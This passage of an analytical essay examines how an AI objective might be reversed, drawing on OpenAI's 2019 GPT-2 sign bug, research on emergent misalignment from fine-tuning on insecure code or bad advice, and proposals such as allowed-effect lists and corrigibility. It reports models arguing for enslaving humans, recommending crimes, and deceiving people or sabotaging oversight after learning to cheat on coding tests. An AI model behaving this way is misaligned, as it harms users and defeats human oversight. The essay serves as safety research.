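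A model that cares only about its score may stop making sense. In one test, the researchers rewarded GPT-2 for text that a program classified as positive, and put no limit on how far its writing could drift. It produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" To prevent this, they normally subtracted a penalty for writing text that the original model would have been unlikely to write. The full objective was

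R = r − β · log(π / ρ).

Here r is the reward model's score for a continuation, π is the probability that the model in training gives it, and ρ is the probability that the original model gave it. β sets the weight of the penalty and is unrelated to the β in the formula for human choices. If training has made a sentence 22,000 times more likely, the logarithm of π/ρ is about 10, and with a β of 0.1 the penalty is 1. The original model hardly ever wrote gibberish, so a model that began to write it regularly would receive a far larger penalty.

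The bug came in when someone reorganised the code. It reversed the sign of the reward, which Ziegler and colleagues say would usually produce incoherent text, but it also reversed the sign of the penalty. The most natural reading is that one flip reversed all of R and the other cancelled its effect on the penalty. Some invented scores show the difference this makes:

| Continuation | r | Penalty | Intended (r − penalty) | All of R reversed (−r + penalty) | Penalty reversed twice (−r − penalty) |
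|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy sentence | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Sexually explicit sentence | −3 | 1 | −4 | 4 | 2 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 10 | −10 | 10 | −10 |

Reversing all of R turns the penalty into a bonus for strange text, so gibberish easily gets the highest score. If the penalty is then reversed a second time, gibberish is penalized as before, and the highest score goes to fluent text that the reward model rates very low.

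This fits the earlier point that reversing one sign in a large program usually won't reverse the program's overall goal. The reversed model was a problem only because the part of the objective that kept its writing competent was not reversed.

People can make the same kind of mistake in plain English. In 2016 Charles Delavan, an aide on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, had to judge whether a security warning sent to the campaign's chairman was genuine. He replied that it was "a legitimate email", and hackers got into the chairman's account. Delavan later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". A garbled reply would have done no harm, because somebody would have asked him what he meant.

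### What the reversed model wrote

The instructions told labellers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, and not to choose it even if its attitude was positive. The reversed model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the passage it started from was innocent. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) calls the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

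The model's output was maximally bad only by the standards of this small task. Hardly anyone would call explicit fiction the worst thing a machine could write, let alone do. But the case supports Yudkowsky's argument well for its size. The developers wanted cheerful stories, so they also told labellers what to reject, and that instruction shaped what the model wrote when the sign was wrong. Without it, the reversed model would probably have written miserable stories instead.

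The labellers didn't need to say how bad explicit text was. OpenAI's account mentions "very low ratings", and labellers in an early version of the experiment did give ratings from 1 to 10, but in the published experiments they only chose the best of four continuations. If three options score 0 and an explicit one scores −3, the usual exponential formula predicts that people will choose the explicit one about 1.6% of the time. If they never choose it, a lower score fits their choices better, and a score of −5 reduces the predicted share to about 0.2%. Unlike ratings from 1 to 10, these scores have no lower limit.

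The instruction was also a coarse label, since it put explicit text and all other offensive text in one category. The reversed model still settled on explicit text instead of spreading its output evenly over the category. Perhaps the reward model scored explicit text lowest, or perhaps it was the easiest offensive text for a model trained on books to produce, because the penalty favours what the original model might have written. A reversed system that scored extinction and torture almost equally might likewise pursue just one of them, and which one could depend on a similarly incidental factor.

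### Why nobody stopped it

The researchers were asleep while the model trained, and noticed the problem only once training had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggest a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which workers on a production line can pull when they see something wrong. It would have let any labeller stop the training.

In at least some of the experiments, labellers were well placed to notice the problem. These experiments used online data collection, in which people judged new text from the model while it was still training, typically returning their answers within about half an hour. The program used these answers to retrain the reward model 19 times during a run.

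If the faulty run worked like this, the labellers' honest answers would have made things worse. Each time they rejected an explicit continuation, the reward model would have learned more about what people disliked, and the reversed model would have become better at producing it. More feedback helps if a system has learned the wrong preferences, but it can't correct a sign error that comes after the feedback. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem leads to much the same conclusion.

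### One in a million or 1 in 30,000

One accident shows that a reversal can happen in a real training run, but not how often, because nobody knows how many runs could have gone wrong in the same way. Developers have little reason to write about ordinary sign errors that stop a system from learning. Ziegler and colleagues described theirs because they found it remarkable. The published record therefore probably misses most sign errors and makes them seem more dramatic than they usually are.

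No rate is known for such reversals, so people have had to guess. In a 2020 forum discussion, someone asked whether the GPT-2 bug meant that a fate worse than death was no longer a remote possibility. A sceptic replied by estimating that an AI that starts out knowing nothing and learns from a reversed objective would have a chance of under one in a million of killing everyone before anybody noticed.

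The sceptic had two main reasons. A system trained on the wrong sign will most likely fail to learn anything, which they said had happened the many times they made this mistake themselves. And if it does learn to behave badly, people will switch it off before it learns to stop them. They didn't go lower than one in a million mainly because they distrusted very small probabilities.

Another participant started at roughly 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten. The sceptic persuaded them to lower that to about 1 in 30,000, but no further, because they could imagine an important AI learning faster than expected or developers being grossly negligent. They also doubted that every system would misbehave while it was still too stupid to be dangerous.

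The two figures measure slightly different things. The sceptic's assumes that the objective has already been reversed, while the other seems to include the chance of a reversal. If only one important system in ten suffered a reversal, the sceptic's overall figure would be under one in ten million, and the two would differ by a factor of more than 300. The sceptic was also estimating the chance that everyone dies. The chance of something worse than death should be lower still, since a reversed system would also need a fairly accurate model of what people dread. Another commenter thought that almost everything else about the AI would have to work perfectly, and that a system with a poor description of human values would use people as raw material.

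The sceptic agreed that a reversed goal could be dangerous in one case, where a system already knows a great deal about the world and then receives a goal as code, which it follows literally. They seriously doubted that anyone would build AI that way. If people did, they added, a sign error would be only one example of the larger problem that people wouldn't know how to write the goal correctly.

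GPT-2 fits neither description neatly. It had already learned to write from web pages and then books before it was trained on the reversed reward, which is why the reversal didn't stop it from learning. Developers still commonly train language models on text first and with rewards afterwards, so the sceptic's remark about systems that learn nothing seems less reassuring for these models than for one that starts from scratch. The sceptic's other reason holds up better, because reward training changes a model's behaviour gradually and anyone who read a few of GPT-2's stories would have noticed the problem.

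A reversed model might try to hide the problem by behaving well until its developers released it. When someone raised this in the discussion, the reply was that a system needs time to learn how to deceive people, so the error should show before then. This is probably right for a model that learns its skills and its goal together, but a model that already understood people and what its developers were checking for would have less to learn.

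The two participants agreed more than their estimates suggest. The sceptic expected sign errors like OpenAI's to happen again, but not to have a large impact on the world. The other also thought people would probably catch such an error in time. They mainly disagreed about how much weight to give the cases in which nobody did.

They also disagreed about whether such small chances should affect what anyone does. If a mugger claimed to be God and threatened to torture an astronomical number of people, the sceptic would put the odds that he was telling the truth at about one in a million, and still wouldn't hand over any money. The more worried participant pointed out that a major AI company had already reversed an objective by accident, and that greater care in future might lower the odds only tenfold, so their estimate didn't come from a reluctance to use small numbers.

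Even if the entire 1 in 30,000 risk were a risk of lasting torture, the earlier illustrative values imply that a designer should accept at most eleven times as much extra extinction risk, or about 1 in 2,700, to remove it. If the risk were one in a million, the limit would be about 1 in 91,000. Leaving human values out of an early AI could easily add more extinction risk than that if it made the system harder to control. Under the illustrative values, the case for Yudkowsky's advice therefore depends heavily on the other ways a system might end up at the bottom of V, such as threats.

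### Ordinary safeguards

Careful programming would prevent many sign errors. One participant thought that an extra hour spent reading the code could have prevented OpenAI's error. The sceptic pointed out that the people who worry about sign flips are mostly not the people who write the code. The sceptic also feared that a campaign about sign flips would make machine learning researchers more likely to dismiss concerns about AI risk as crazy, and that this would do more harm than good even if the risk were 1 in 30,000.

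Developers can also test for the error without accepting any theory about fates worse than death. Before training, they could run a cheerful sentence and an explicit one through the program and check which gets the higher score. They would have to check the final number that training maximises, because in the table above the reward model's own scores are correct in every column and the error is in how the rest of the program uses them.

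A similar check could run during training. In the online experiments, Ziegler and colleagues regularly showed labellers two continuations from the original model and two from the model in training, and asked them to choose the best of the four. A program could stop the training if labellers chose the original model's work 20 times in a row, even if the researchers were asleep. If the models were equally good, people would choose the original's work about half the time, and the chance of their doing so in any given 20 cases in a row would be about one in a million. People preferred the properly trained cheerful model to the original 88% of the time, so a healthy run would be very unlikely to produce such a streak, whereas a reversed one would produce it quickly.

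Error-correcting memory can repair a bit that a cosmic ray has flipped. Developers could also have separate teams write the objective independently, and refuse to run the system if the versions conflict.

Checks for reversed objectives are of little use if they stop when training ends. A commenter imagined a programmer who changes the meaning of a true-or-false setting in a database but doesn't update every program that reads it. A system that is still learning after its release might then start to worsen what it was meant to improve. Others thought that such an obvious error would be easy to catch. The commenter replied that organisations already have careful staff and automated tests, and that disasters happen when all of them fail at once. A system running on a large computing cluster might also learn so fast that staff could miss the problem during a short break.

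Using several safeguards helps less if they can fail for the same reason. Suppose a developer has three checks, each of which misses one sign error in 100. If the checks fail independently, all three will miss the same error one time in a million. But if all three were built on the same misunderstanding of what "high" means, they could all miss it one time in 100. This is one reason some people prefer an objective that stays tolerable when reversed.

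### Reversal on purpose

Tests for accidental errors do little to stop someone who wants the sign reversed. In the best-known example, reported in 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues used drug-discovery software that proposes new molecules and normally avoids those it predicts to be toxic. They made it seek toxicity instead, and within hours it had proposed thousands of molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons. They did this to prepare for a conference about the security risks of new technology, and didn't make any of the molecules.

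The software had to recognise poisons to avoid them, and the same knowledge was useful for finding them. The case resembles Yudkowsky's argument more closely than the GPT-2 accident does in that its predictions concerned things that could kill people. But the software only produced a list. It could not make the molecules and had no plans of its own, so people would still have had to do everything needed to turn a prediction into a weapon.

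The researchers reversed the objective deliberately, so the exercise isn't evidence that accidental reversals are more likely. It does show that a system's good purpose gives little protection once someone with access wants the opposite. To guard against that person, a developer needs to control who can change the objective, which matters more in this case than preventing a misplaced minus sign.

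## Experiments that turn language models against their trained values

The drug-discovery researchers had to change their software's objective, but a language model can turn hostile without anyone reversing its objective or asking for hostility. When researchers train a finished chat model a little further on one kind of bad example, it can start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this effect by accident and called it emergent misalignment in a 2025 paper, a version of which *Nature* published in 2026. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. Afterwards the model argued for enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on topics other than programming. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect didn't appear when the training code was secure,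 or when the same kind of flawed code was presented as educational. So it seems to matter that the answer looks like something only a careless or malicious assistant would write.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the comparison with four models. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers.

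| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on insecure code lowered the average score far more than training on secure code in every model. But even the lowest average is closer to the middle of the scale than to the bottom, where a system that always gave the worst answer would score.

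Other kinds of bad examples can also make a model misaligned. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Each set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. When a user asked for ways to get money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

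### How small the change can be

The training sets are tiny compared with what a model has already learned from. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) reports that 800 wrong answers to trivia questions were enough to produce misalignment. Only part of the training set has to be bad. Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment when a quarter of the health answers were wrong, though with code it took three quarters.

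Researchers can get a similar result without retraining the model. A sparse autoencoder breaks the numbers a model uses to represent text into features, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as sarcasm. Wang and colleagues looked for features that became more active after training on bad advice, and picked out ten that strongly controlled misalignment. They named the most powerful one the "toxic persona". Adding a multiple of this feature to the numbers inside ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

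This worked even better in Google's Gemma 3 27B, one of four open models that Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. A single feature made the model give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after training on bad examples.

Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a simpler method to find similar directions, which they called persona vectors. They recorded a model's internal numbers under instructions to be evil and under instructions to be kind, then took the difference between the averages. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers can subtract this vector to suppress the trait, or track it to monitor the model. *SYNC* (2026), which borrows the evil trait, describes it as treating harm to people as something to pursue or supply.

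A developer who used this method to make a model safer would store a vector describing an evil character in the system, with a minus sign to steer the model away from it. If someone reversed that sign by mistake, the model would move towards the character. This setup is the nearest thing in current language models to the design Yudkowsky warned about, and the error would be as small as the one in OpenAI's 2019 code. But the vector describes how a model behaves when told to be evil, which may be very different from the outcome people would rank lowest.

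### Why the harm spreads

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues argue in a 2026 paper that broad misalignment is easier to produce than misalignment confined to one task, which would help explain why training on flawed code changed more than the code the models wrote. Wang and colleagues offer a plausible reason. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict a huge amount of text and so learns to imitate many kinds of character, including some who would give bad advice. Strengthening one of those characters is a quick way to fit examples of bad advice, but it also strengthens the character's other habits.

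Their experiments with reinforcement learning support this. They rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, for giving wrong answers. A reward is only a number, so it carries much less information than thousands of written examples, yet the misalignment still spread. The model sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona in its reasoning. Since so little information was enough to bring out this persona, the model had probably already learned it before this training.

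Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far the harm spreads. They trained five models on unsafe medical or sports advice in many different ways, and compared how often each gave unsafe answers inside and outside the subject of its training. Call these rates p and q. The results for each pair of subjects fell close to a line of the form

Φ⁻¹(q) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(p),

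where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.5. A model that gives unsafe medical advice 84% of the time will then give unsafe advice about home repairs 50% of the time. If gentler training lowers the medical rate to 50%, the other rate falls to about 31%. Most changes to the training moved a model along the same line, so they reduced the spread mainly by teaching less of the bad behaviour.

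Training only the last few layers of the network made the line flatter. For medical advice and home repairs, β was 0.37 when the researchers trained the last three layers and 0.63 when they trained the first three. Training only the last layers can therefore keep more of the harm within one subject.

Flattery spread to other topics even more readily than unsafe advice did. Models trained to flatter people about legal questions flattered them about money and sport nearly as often. So harmful behavior isn't the only kind that spreads, and spreading doesn't require reversing a model's values. A model picks up a manner from a few examples and uses it elsewhere, whether that manner is hostile or flattering.

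Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that the models acquire a general evil character. For 822 questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, they measured how closely the original model's internal representation of each question resembled those of the training examples. After training, questions further from the examples tended to get less evil answers. The correlation averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training set, where −1 would mean that distance predicted the order perfectly.

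This is good evidence against a reversal of V. A system that minimised V would be as harmful about gardening as about medicine, because it would have the same goal in both. Li and colleagues found no such consistent fading in models they had simply told to be evil, although the pattern varied a lot between models. Those models also gave more harmful answers on average than models trained on insecure code.

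A single internal direction did not account for every case. When Li and colleagues removed the direction associated with misalignment from a model trained on bad medical advice, its rate of misaligned answers fell from 4.48% to 1.30%. When they instead removed the direction found in a version of the same model trained on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.28%. If both kinds of training had acted through the same direction, removing either one should have lowered the rate. However, Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona more active in all their misaligned versions of GPT-4o, including those trained on code, so whether different kinds of training share a direction may depend on the model or the method.

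### Villains in the training text

Two explanations of the hostile character would have different consequences for Yudkowsky's argument. Learning good values may have made the opposite values easy for the model to adopt. Alternatively, the model may be imitating villains from the many stories in its training data, which it could do whatever its own values are.

If misalignment came from learned good values, models without safety training should be harder to corrupt. Wang and colleagues tested this with a version of GPT-4o trained to help with every request. After training on bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did. In the reinforcement learning experiments, versions of o3-mini without safety training became more misaligned than those with it. These results favour the explanation that misalignment comes from villains in the training text, but not decisively, because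 a model without safety training has still learned from that text what people value, and has still learned to be helpful.

The features are also linked to stories. The toxic persona feature responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and several of the other nine respond to sarcasm or fan fiction. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for text that activated the features behind misalignment in their own models. They found dark fictional characters, accounts of domination and abuse, and a lot of mockery. The pages came from a public collection that may differ from the models' training data, and a page that activates a feature didn't necessarily help create it.

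However, training a chat model on text about villains isn't enough to make it act like a villain. When Vetter and colleagues trained models on the human-written pages, reworked as answers to questions, at most 4.58% of the answers were misaligned, and in that case about a third of the answers were incoherent. They then had a language model write new questions and answers based on the same pages. Training on those produced up to 10.42% misaligned answers from a model that remained coherent, while questions and answers based on random pages produced 3.96% from the same model. They suggest that the training may attach a character the model already knows to its role as an assistant, but they can't tell whether this is due to the question-and-answer format or to something about the way language models write.

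Training a model on good goals can also lead it to adopt bad ones. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator from the later films, in which the robot protects people. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it took on the goals of the killer robot in the first film, which is set in that year. Nothing in the training examples described those goals, so the model must have drawn on information about the films from its earlier training. Teaching good conduct seems to have brought its opposite closer here because people wrote a plot that connects the two, in which the good robot and the bad one look the same. There may be no such plot connecting an ordinary assistant to its opposite.

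One of the ten features is harder to explain by villainous characters alone. Wang and colleagues labelled it "what not to do", because it responds to sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense. A model that can represent what is sensible and has a general way of expressing the opposite has something like the short instruction that turns V into −V. Sarcasm doesn't depend on any particular character, but people use it for jokes, and nobody has shown that it can reverse a whole system of values.

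The two explanations also overlap, because writers invent villains by thinking about what readers dread. Villains therefore roughly show what ranks low in V, but they are a selective sample because stories favour cruelty that is dramatic and easy to describe.

### Hostile answers and reversed values

A system that minimised V would make bad choices consistently. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained one model separately on six kinds of bad example and asked each version 350 questions designed to draw out harmful answers. The versions trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports and bad medical advice nearly always picked a description of a misaligned AI as the one like them. Those trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice picked the aligned AI every time, though they also gave many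 harmful answers.

A clever enemy of humanity would be unlikely to claim to be harmless while giving openly harmful answers to the same people. The version trained on insecure code also usually failed to recognise its own very harmful answers. Shown one alongside a substitute, it chose its own as the more typical only 14% of the time, compared with 97% for its harmless answers. All six versions answered some questions harmfully on one attempt and harmlessly on another.

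Trivial changes to a question can affect how harmful a model's answer is as much as the question's content does. Li and colleagues added random words or fragments of words to the end of eight questions, which left the meaning largely unchanged. The average harmfulness of a model's answers to the same question varied by 50 to 75 points on a 100-point scale, depending on what was added. It's hard to attribute a settled goal to a system whose answers change this much in response to such small additions.

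Costa and Vicente found another kind of instability when they had models play 100 characters and rate statements about morality from 0 to 5. GPT-4o gave one of the two extreme ratings 19% of the time before further training, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Its ratings also became less repeatable. A system seeking the lowest point of V has to distinguish the terrible from the merely bad, and these models became worse at expressing degrees. However, the models gave these ratings in character, and the rise after training on secure code shows that part of the change comes from further training of any kind.

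Vaugrante and colleagues came closest to testing for a reversal of values. They gave versions of GPT-4.1 a standard questionnaire about care, equality, loyalty and other moral concerns, and asked them to describe their own morals. On their scale, −0.5 represents the side the original model favoured, 0.5 the opposite side, and 0 no preference. An exact reversal would flip the sign of the original score.

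| Test | Before bad examples | After bad examples | Exact reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, wrong trivia | −0.17 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Self-description, wrong trivia | −0.32 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Questionnaire, insecure code | −0.17 | −0.29 | 0.17 |

Vaugrante and colleagues describe the pattern as an inversion. The scores of the models trained on wrong trivia did cross zero, but they ended up close to it, as would those of a model that answered at random. The models trained on insecure code moved further towards the side the original model had favoured, which is the opposite of an inversion. These scores are averages, and the shift varied between moral concerns. It was especially clear for care versus harm.

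Another of their tests supports a reversal more strongly. When offered a harmless and a harmful course of action, the models trained on wrong trivia chose the harmful one about 92% of the time, while the original models almost never did. But training on 800 wrong answers may simply have taught the models to pick the answer that looks wrong, which in this test is the harmful one. The models trained on insecure code, which were not trained to answer questions wrongly, chose the harmful option only 19% of the time.

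A better test would use the method of Mazeika and colleagues to rank outcomes by a model's choices before and after the bad examples, and check whether the whole ranking had reversed. The choices would have to include one between extinction and lasting torture.

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from single answers, which can't show whether a model would pursue harm through a long series of actions. Hostile answers also may not reliably predict how a model acts when given a task. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to cheat on real coding problems scored 0% on their main test for misalignment, but deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often.

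The hostile answers are also too theatrical to come from a system that competently pursues the worst outcome. Such a system would do better to hide its aim, because openly telling people to rob a bank would get it switched off. With its strongest feature turned up, Gemma 3 generated text that described it as a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans, sometimes labeled as hypothetical.

It would also try to keep its goal, whereas these models are easy to change back. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated misaligned answers from the model trained on insecure code by training it on fewer than 200 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) warns that such quick recoveries can be misleading. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to realign the models at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. With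 the lengths matched, the researchers could make the same models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. Either way, it takes little training to move a model between the two kinds of behaviour.

A hostile character doesn't have to minimise V to be a hyperexistential risk. Unlike the paperclip maker, a tyrant needs living subjects, and the first misaligned models produced text about enslaving humanity as well as killing it. The computer in Ellison's story is a villain of this kind, and language models' training text presumably includes descriptions of it. If a powerful system took on such a character, it might keep people alive to suffer even though nobody had put a rating of torture into its goal. Leaving V out of the goal would not prevent this, because the character comes from the training text. Some researchers would therefore rather filter that text.

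## Proposals that leave part of human values out

Several older proposals change what developers ask a system to pursue, whereas filtering the training text changes what it knows. None of these proposals needs a complete V, so any of them might keep fates worse than death out of the goal. Whether a proposal does so depends on what its objective ranks lowest, what the system would seek if an error reversed that objective, and what someone could threaten in order to control the system.

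### Allowed effects and forbidden harms

Yudkowsky's alternative to learning all human values is a task-directed AI that avoids all effects except those on a list its operators have approved. Suppose such a system runs an excavator, and its list lets it move soil within the building site, burn fuel and make noise during working hours. It won't bury the man next door or repaint his fence, because neither is on the list. Its goal contains no judgement that burying people is bad.

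The operators could instead write a list of forbidden harms. Either list will have gaps, but gaps in a list of forbidden harms can be more dangerous. If the operators forget to allow exhaust fumes, they will find out within a minute because the excavator won't start, whereas if they forget to forbid cutting through a gas main, they may not find out until there is an explosion. The dath ilan safeguards include a rule that designers should draw boundaries by ruling things in, not by ruling things out.

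The lists also have different effects when an error reverses them. In the invented scores below, both systems get 1 point for finishing the task. The first loses points for every unapproved change, and the second loses points for every forbidden harm, with more lost for worse harms.

| Outcome | Allowed effects | Reversed | Forbidden harms | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task done, nothing else changed | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
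| Nothing happens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone dies as the system takes the planet apart | −1,000 | 1,000 | −10 | 10 |
| Lasting torture | −50 | 50 | −100 | 100 |

If reversed, the first system would change as much as it could and probably kill everyone in the process, as a paperclip maximizer would. The second would seek torture, because its designers had recorded torture as the worst thing on the list.

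The first result depends on how the system measures change. If it counts rearranged matter, keeping people alive in agony is a small change compared with taking the planet apart. If it counts how much people would mind, the goal again includes their ratings of suffering.

The task can also bring suffering into the goal. If an error reversed only the score for the task, the excavator might fill in holes instead of digging them. A system meant to relieve hospital patients' pain would cause pain instead, perhaps while still avoiding any effect outside the hospital. OpenAI's reversed GPT-2 similarly stayed fluent because the penalty for strange text still worked. So Yudkowsky's approach probably offers more protection in engineering than in medicine.

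If the system's objective counts only changes the system causes itself, a threat to torture people gives no leverage over it. A threatener would have to threaten the task, which puts only 1 point at risk in the table. If the objective also counts changes that other people cause, anyone with a large enough bomb has some leverage. But that leverage depends on how much the bomb would change, so the threatener gains nothing by choosing the cruellest option.

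Writing the list is the hard part. A plan to cure a common disease would have millions of effects, from the price of glassware to the number of people who live to ninety, and no operator could approve them one at a time. Operators could approve broad categories, such as "whatever follows from people being healthier", but a broad category might permit something terrible that nobody had thought of. Operators would also depend on the system to describe its plans honestly. A short list is safe but may rule out most of the tasks that justify building an advanced AI.

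### Learning a small part of what people value

A system could also learn only a few human values. In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* (2015), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano contrasts learning what people want in the long run with learning the smaller goals they pursue along the way. In *What is narrow value learning?* (2019), Rohin Shah describes narrow value learning as producing the behaviour people want in a limited domain, without expecting that behaviour to carry over to unfamiliar situations.

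A cleaning robot that learned only how someone likes their kitchen would rank a filthy kitchen as the worst outcome. If an error reversed its goal, it would make a mess, and anyone trying to coerce it would have to threaten to dirty the kitchen. But "narrow" can also mean short-term. In a 2017 essay on corrigibility, Christiano describes an agent that serves a person's short-term preferences, including the preference to be able to switch it off. Such an agent doesn't need to learn what people want for the far future, but it does need to learn what they want now, and hardly any short-term preference is stronger than wanting severe pain to stop. Limiting an agent to short-term preferences therefore does much less to keep suffering out of its goal than limiting it to a single subject.

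Limits on subject matter tend to loosen as a product improves. An assistant that starts with email might later book travel, then manage prescriptions, then monitor an elderly parent. Each domain is narrow, but together they cover much of what someone cares about. Skalse and colleagues' result about combining sources of data applies here too, because what the assistant learns in one domain can settle questions that another left open.

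Shah also suggests in *Following human norms* (2019) that an AI could learn what not to do. People with different goals get along largely because everyone follows some rules, and an AI that followed those rules too might avoid the worst disasters without knowing what anyone ultimately wants.

Norms are in effect a list of forbidden harms, which people rank by severity. Courts punish torture more severely than shoplifting, so a system that learned legal penalties would learn part of how V ranks the worst outcomes. If the system learned only whether an action broke a rule, its reversed version would score as well for dropping litter as for torture. The designer would also have to keep the system from counting violations, because a reversed system that counted them would commit as many as it could.

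A system that follows norms is fairly hard to coerce with threats, because most norms govern one's own actions. If someone threatens to torture a stranger unless the system helps them, the system can refuse without breaking a rule against torture. A rule requiring it to protect people would give the threatener some leverage again.

Shah himself points out that powerful AI may change the world faster than norms can adapt. For instance, society has no settled rule about how many copies of a person's mind a machine may run, because nobody can make such a copy yet. Rules about what not to do also don't specify what the system should do, so it still needs a goal from another source.

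In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), David Dalrymple, who works on AI with mathematical safety guarantees, proposes the "deontic sufficiency hypothesis". It holds that people could find a set of understandable features of possible futures such that, if all the features stayed near 0, an existential catastrophe would be unlikely. The set would not have to include what makes a future good.

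Each of Dalrymple's features runs from minus infinity up to 0. To help avoid fates worse than death, the scale should have a lower limit rather than an upper one. Suppose one feature is minus the number of people killed and another is minus the number of years people spend in captivity. The first can't fall much below −8 billion, because there are only about that many people to kill. The second can keep falling for as long as the prisoners live. A system that tried to minimize the sum of the two would get a lower total by imprisoning people for a very long time than by killing them, even though neither feature measures pain.

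Setting a minimum for each feature would limit this. Using the features only as a test that plans must pass would also help, because reversing the test would let dangerous plans through but wouldn't start a search for the worst one. Neither change would show that the list of features was complete, and nobody has written a list that most researchers accept.

### Staying correctable as the only goal

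A system that people could always correct might not need to learn their values in advance. Most early work on this property, called corrigibility, tried to add it to a system that had another goal, such as curing cancer. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2024 that the other goal would give the system reasons to resist correction, and that corrigibility should be its only goal.

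In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) describe how developers might train language models in this way. The system would try to help a designated person, its "principal", to understand, guide, correct and control it. It would accept being shut down, point out its own possible flaws and ask for advice before doing anything irreversible. In their sample training text, a principal tells the system to throw away all the food in a pantry. A system that instead gives the unexpired cans to a food bank fails the test, because it is pursuing something other than the principal's control.

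Christiano expects corrigibility to be easier to achieve. He argues that if people want an AI they can correct, an AI that serves their short-term preferences will be correctable. Harms replies that someone who asks for coffee mostly wants coffee. If the system saw a way to cure cancer instead, it might stop following instructions because it concluded that the person would prefer the cure.

Yudkowsky has speculated that corrigibility may have a compact core that would be the same if aliens were building the AI. An objective that aliens could share would contain nothing about what humans in particular dread, so it would satisfy his principle very well. But he thinks this core is too hard to pin down for an AI that people have to build in a hurry.

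The objective gives its lowest score to a principal with no control, so a reversed system would try to bring that about. Killing the principal would be enough if a dead person's control counts as zero. But if the designers measure control by how closely events follow the principal's wishes, doing the opposite of everything the principal wanted would score even lower than killing them. The reversed system would then have a reason to keep the principal alive, and its actions would depend on what the principal dreaded.

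A badly chosen measure of control could cause harm even without a reversal. If control means how much depends on the principal's choices, a system could increase it by making the wrong choice catastrophic. Potham and Harms want researchers to develop a formal measure that could serve as a reward, and that measure would have to avoid both this problem and reversal.

A threat to torture strangers would not directly coerce such a system. The principal is easier to coerce, and someone who kidnapped the principal's children could make both the principal and the system obey. V still affects what happens, but through the principal, who already has it.

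A cruel principal would be worse, because a system with no values of its own has no reason to refuse an order to torture people. In the sample training text, a system that refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust fails the test, like the one that gave away the canned food. Potham and Harms therefore call for certified principals, legal liability and technical limits that block certain harmful actions whatever the principal orders. The limits would have to be separate from the system's goal, because including them would add a second goal. They would also have the drawbacks of any list of forbidden harms.

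In an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Harms called the plan "extremely dangerous" and said that slowing AI development would be much wiser if people could manage it. He also said that essentially nobody had tested the idea. The 2025 paper proposes experiments on models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but reports no results.

Harms agrees with Yudkowsky that a hurried design shouldn't contain the true V, though he regards this as almost a side effect of his proposal. But Yudkowsky's dath ilan safeguards forbid detailed models of other minds, while Harms wants a system that spends much of its time thinking about its principal. Such a system would learn a great deal about what one person fears, even though its goal would leave V out.

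### Leaving information out of the training data

Researchers have tried to make language models that lack knowledge of dangerous science, but nobody has tried to train a model that lacks the information needed to work out which outcomes are worse than death.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. Before training, a program searched the documents for terms associated with biological weapons, such as "pathogen". The strict filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of those in the main training stage and 9% in the final stage. A milder version used a small classifier in the final stage to keep flagged documents that looked harmless.

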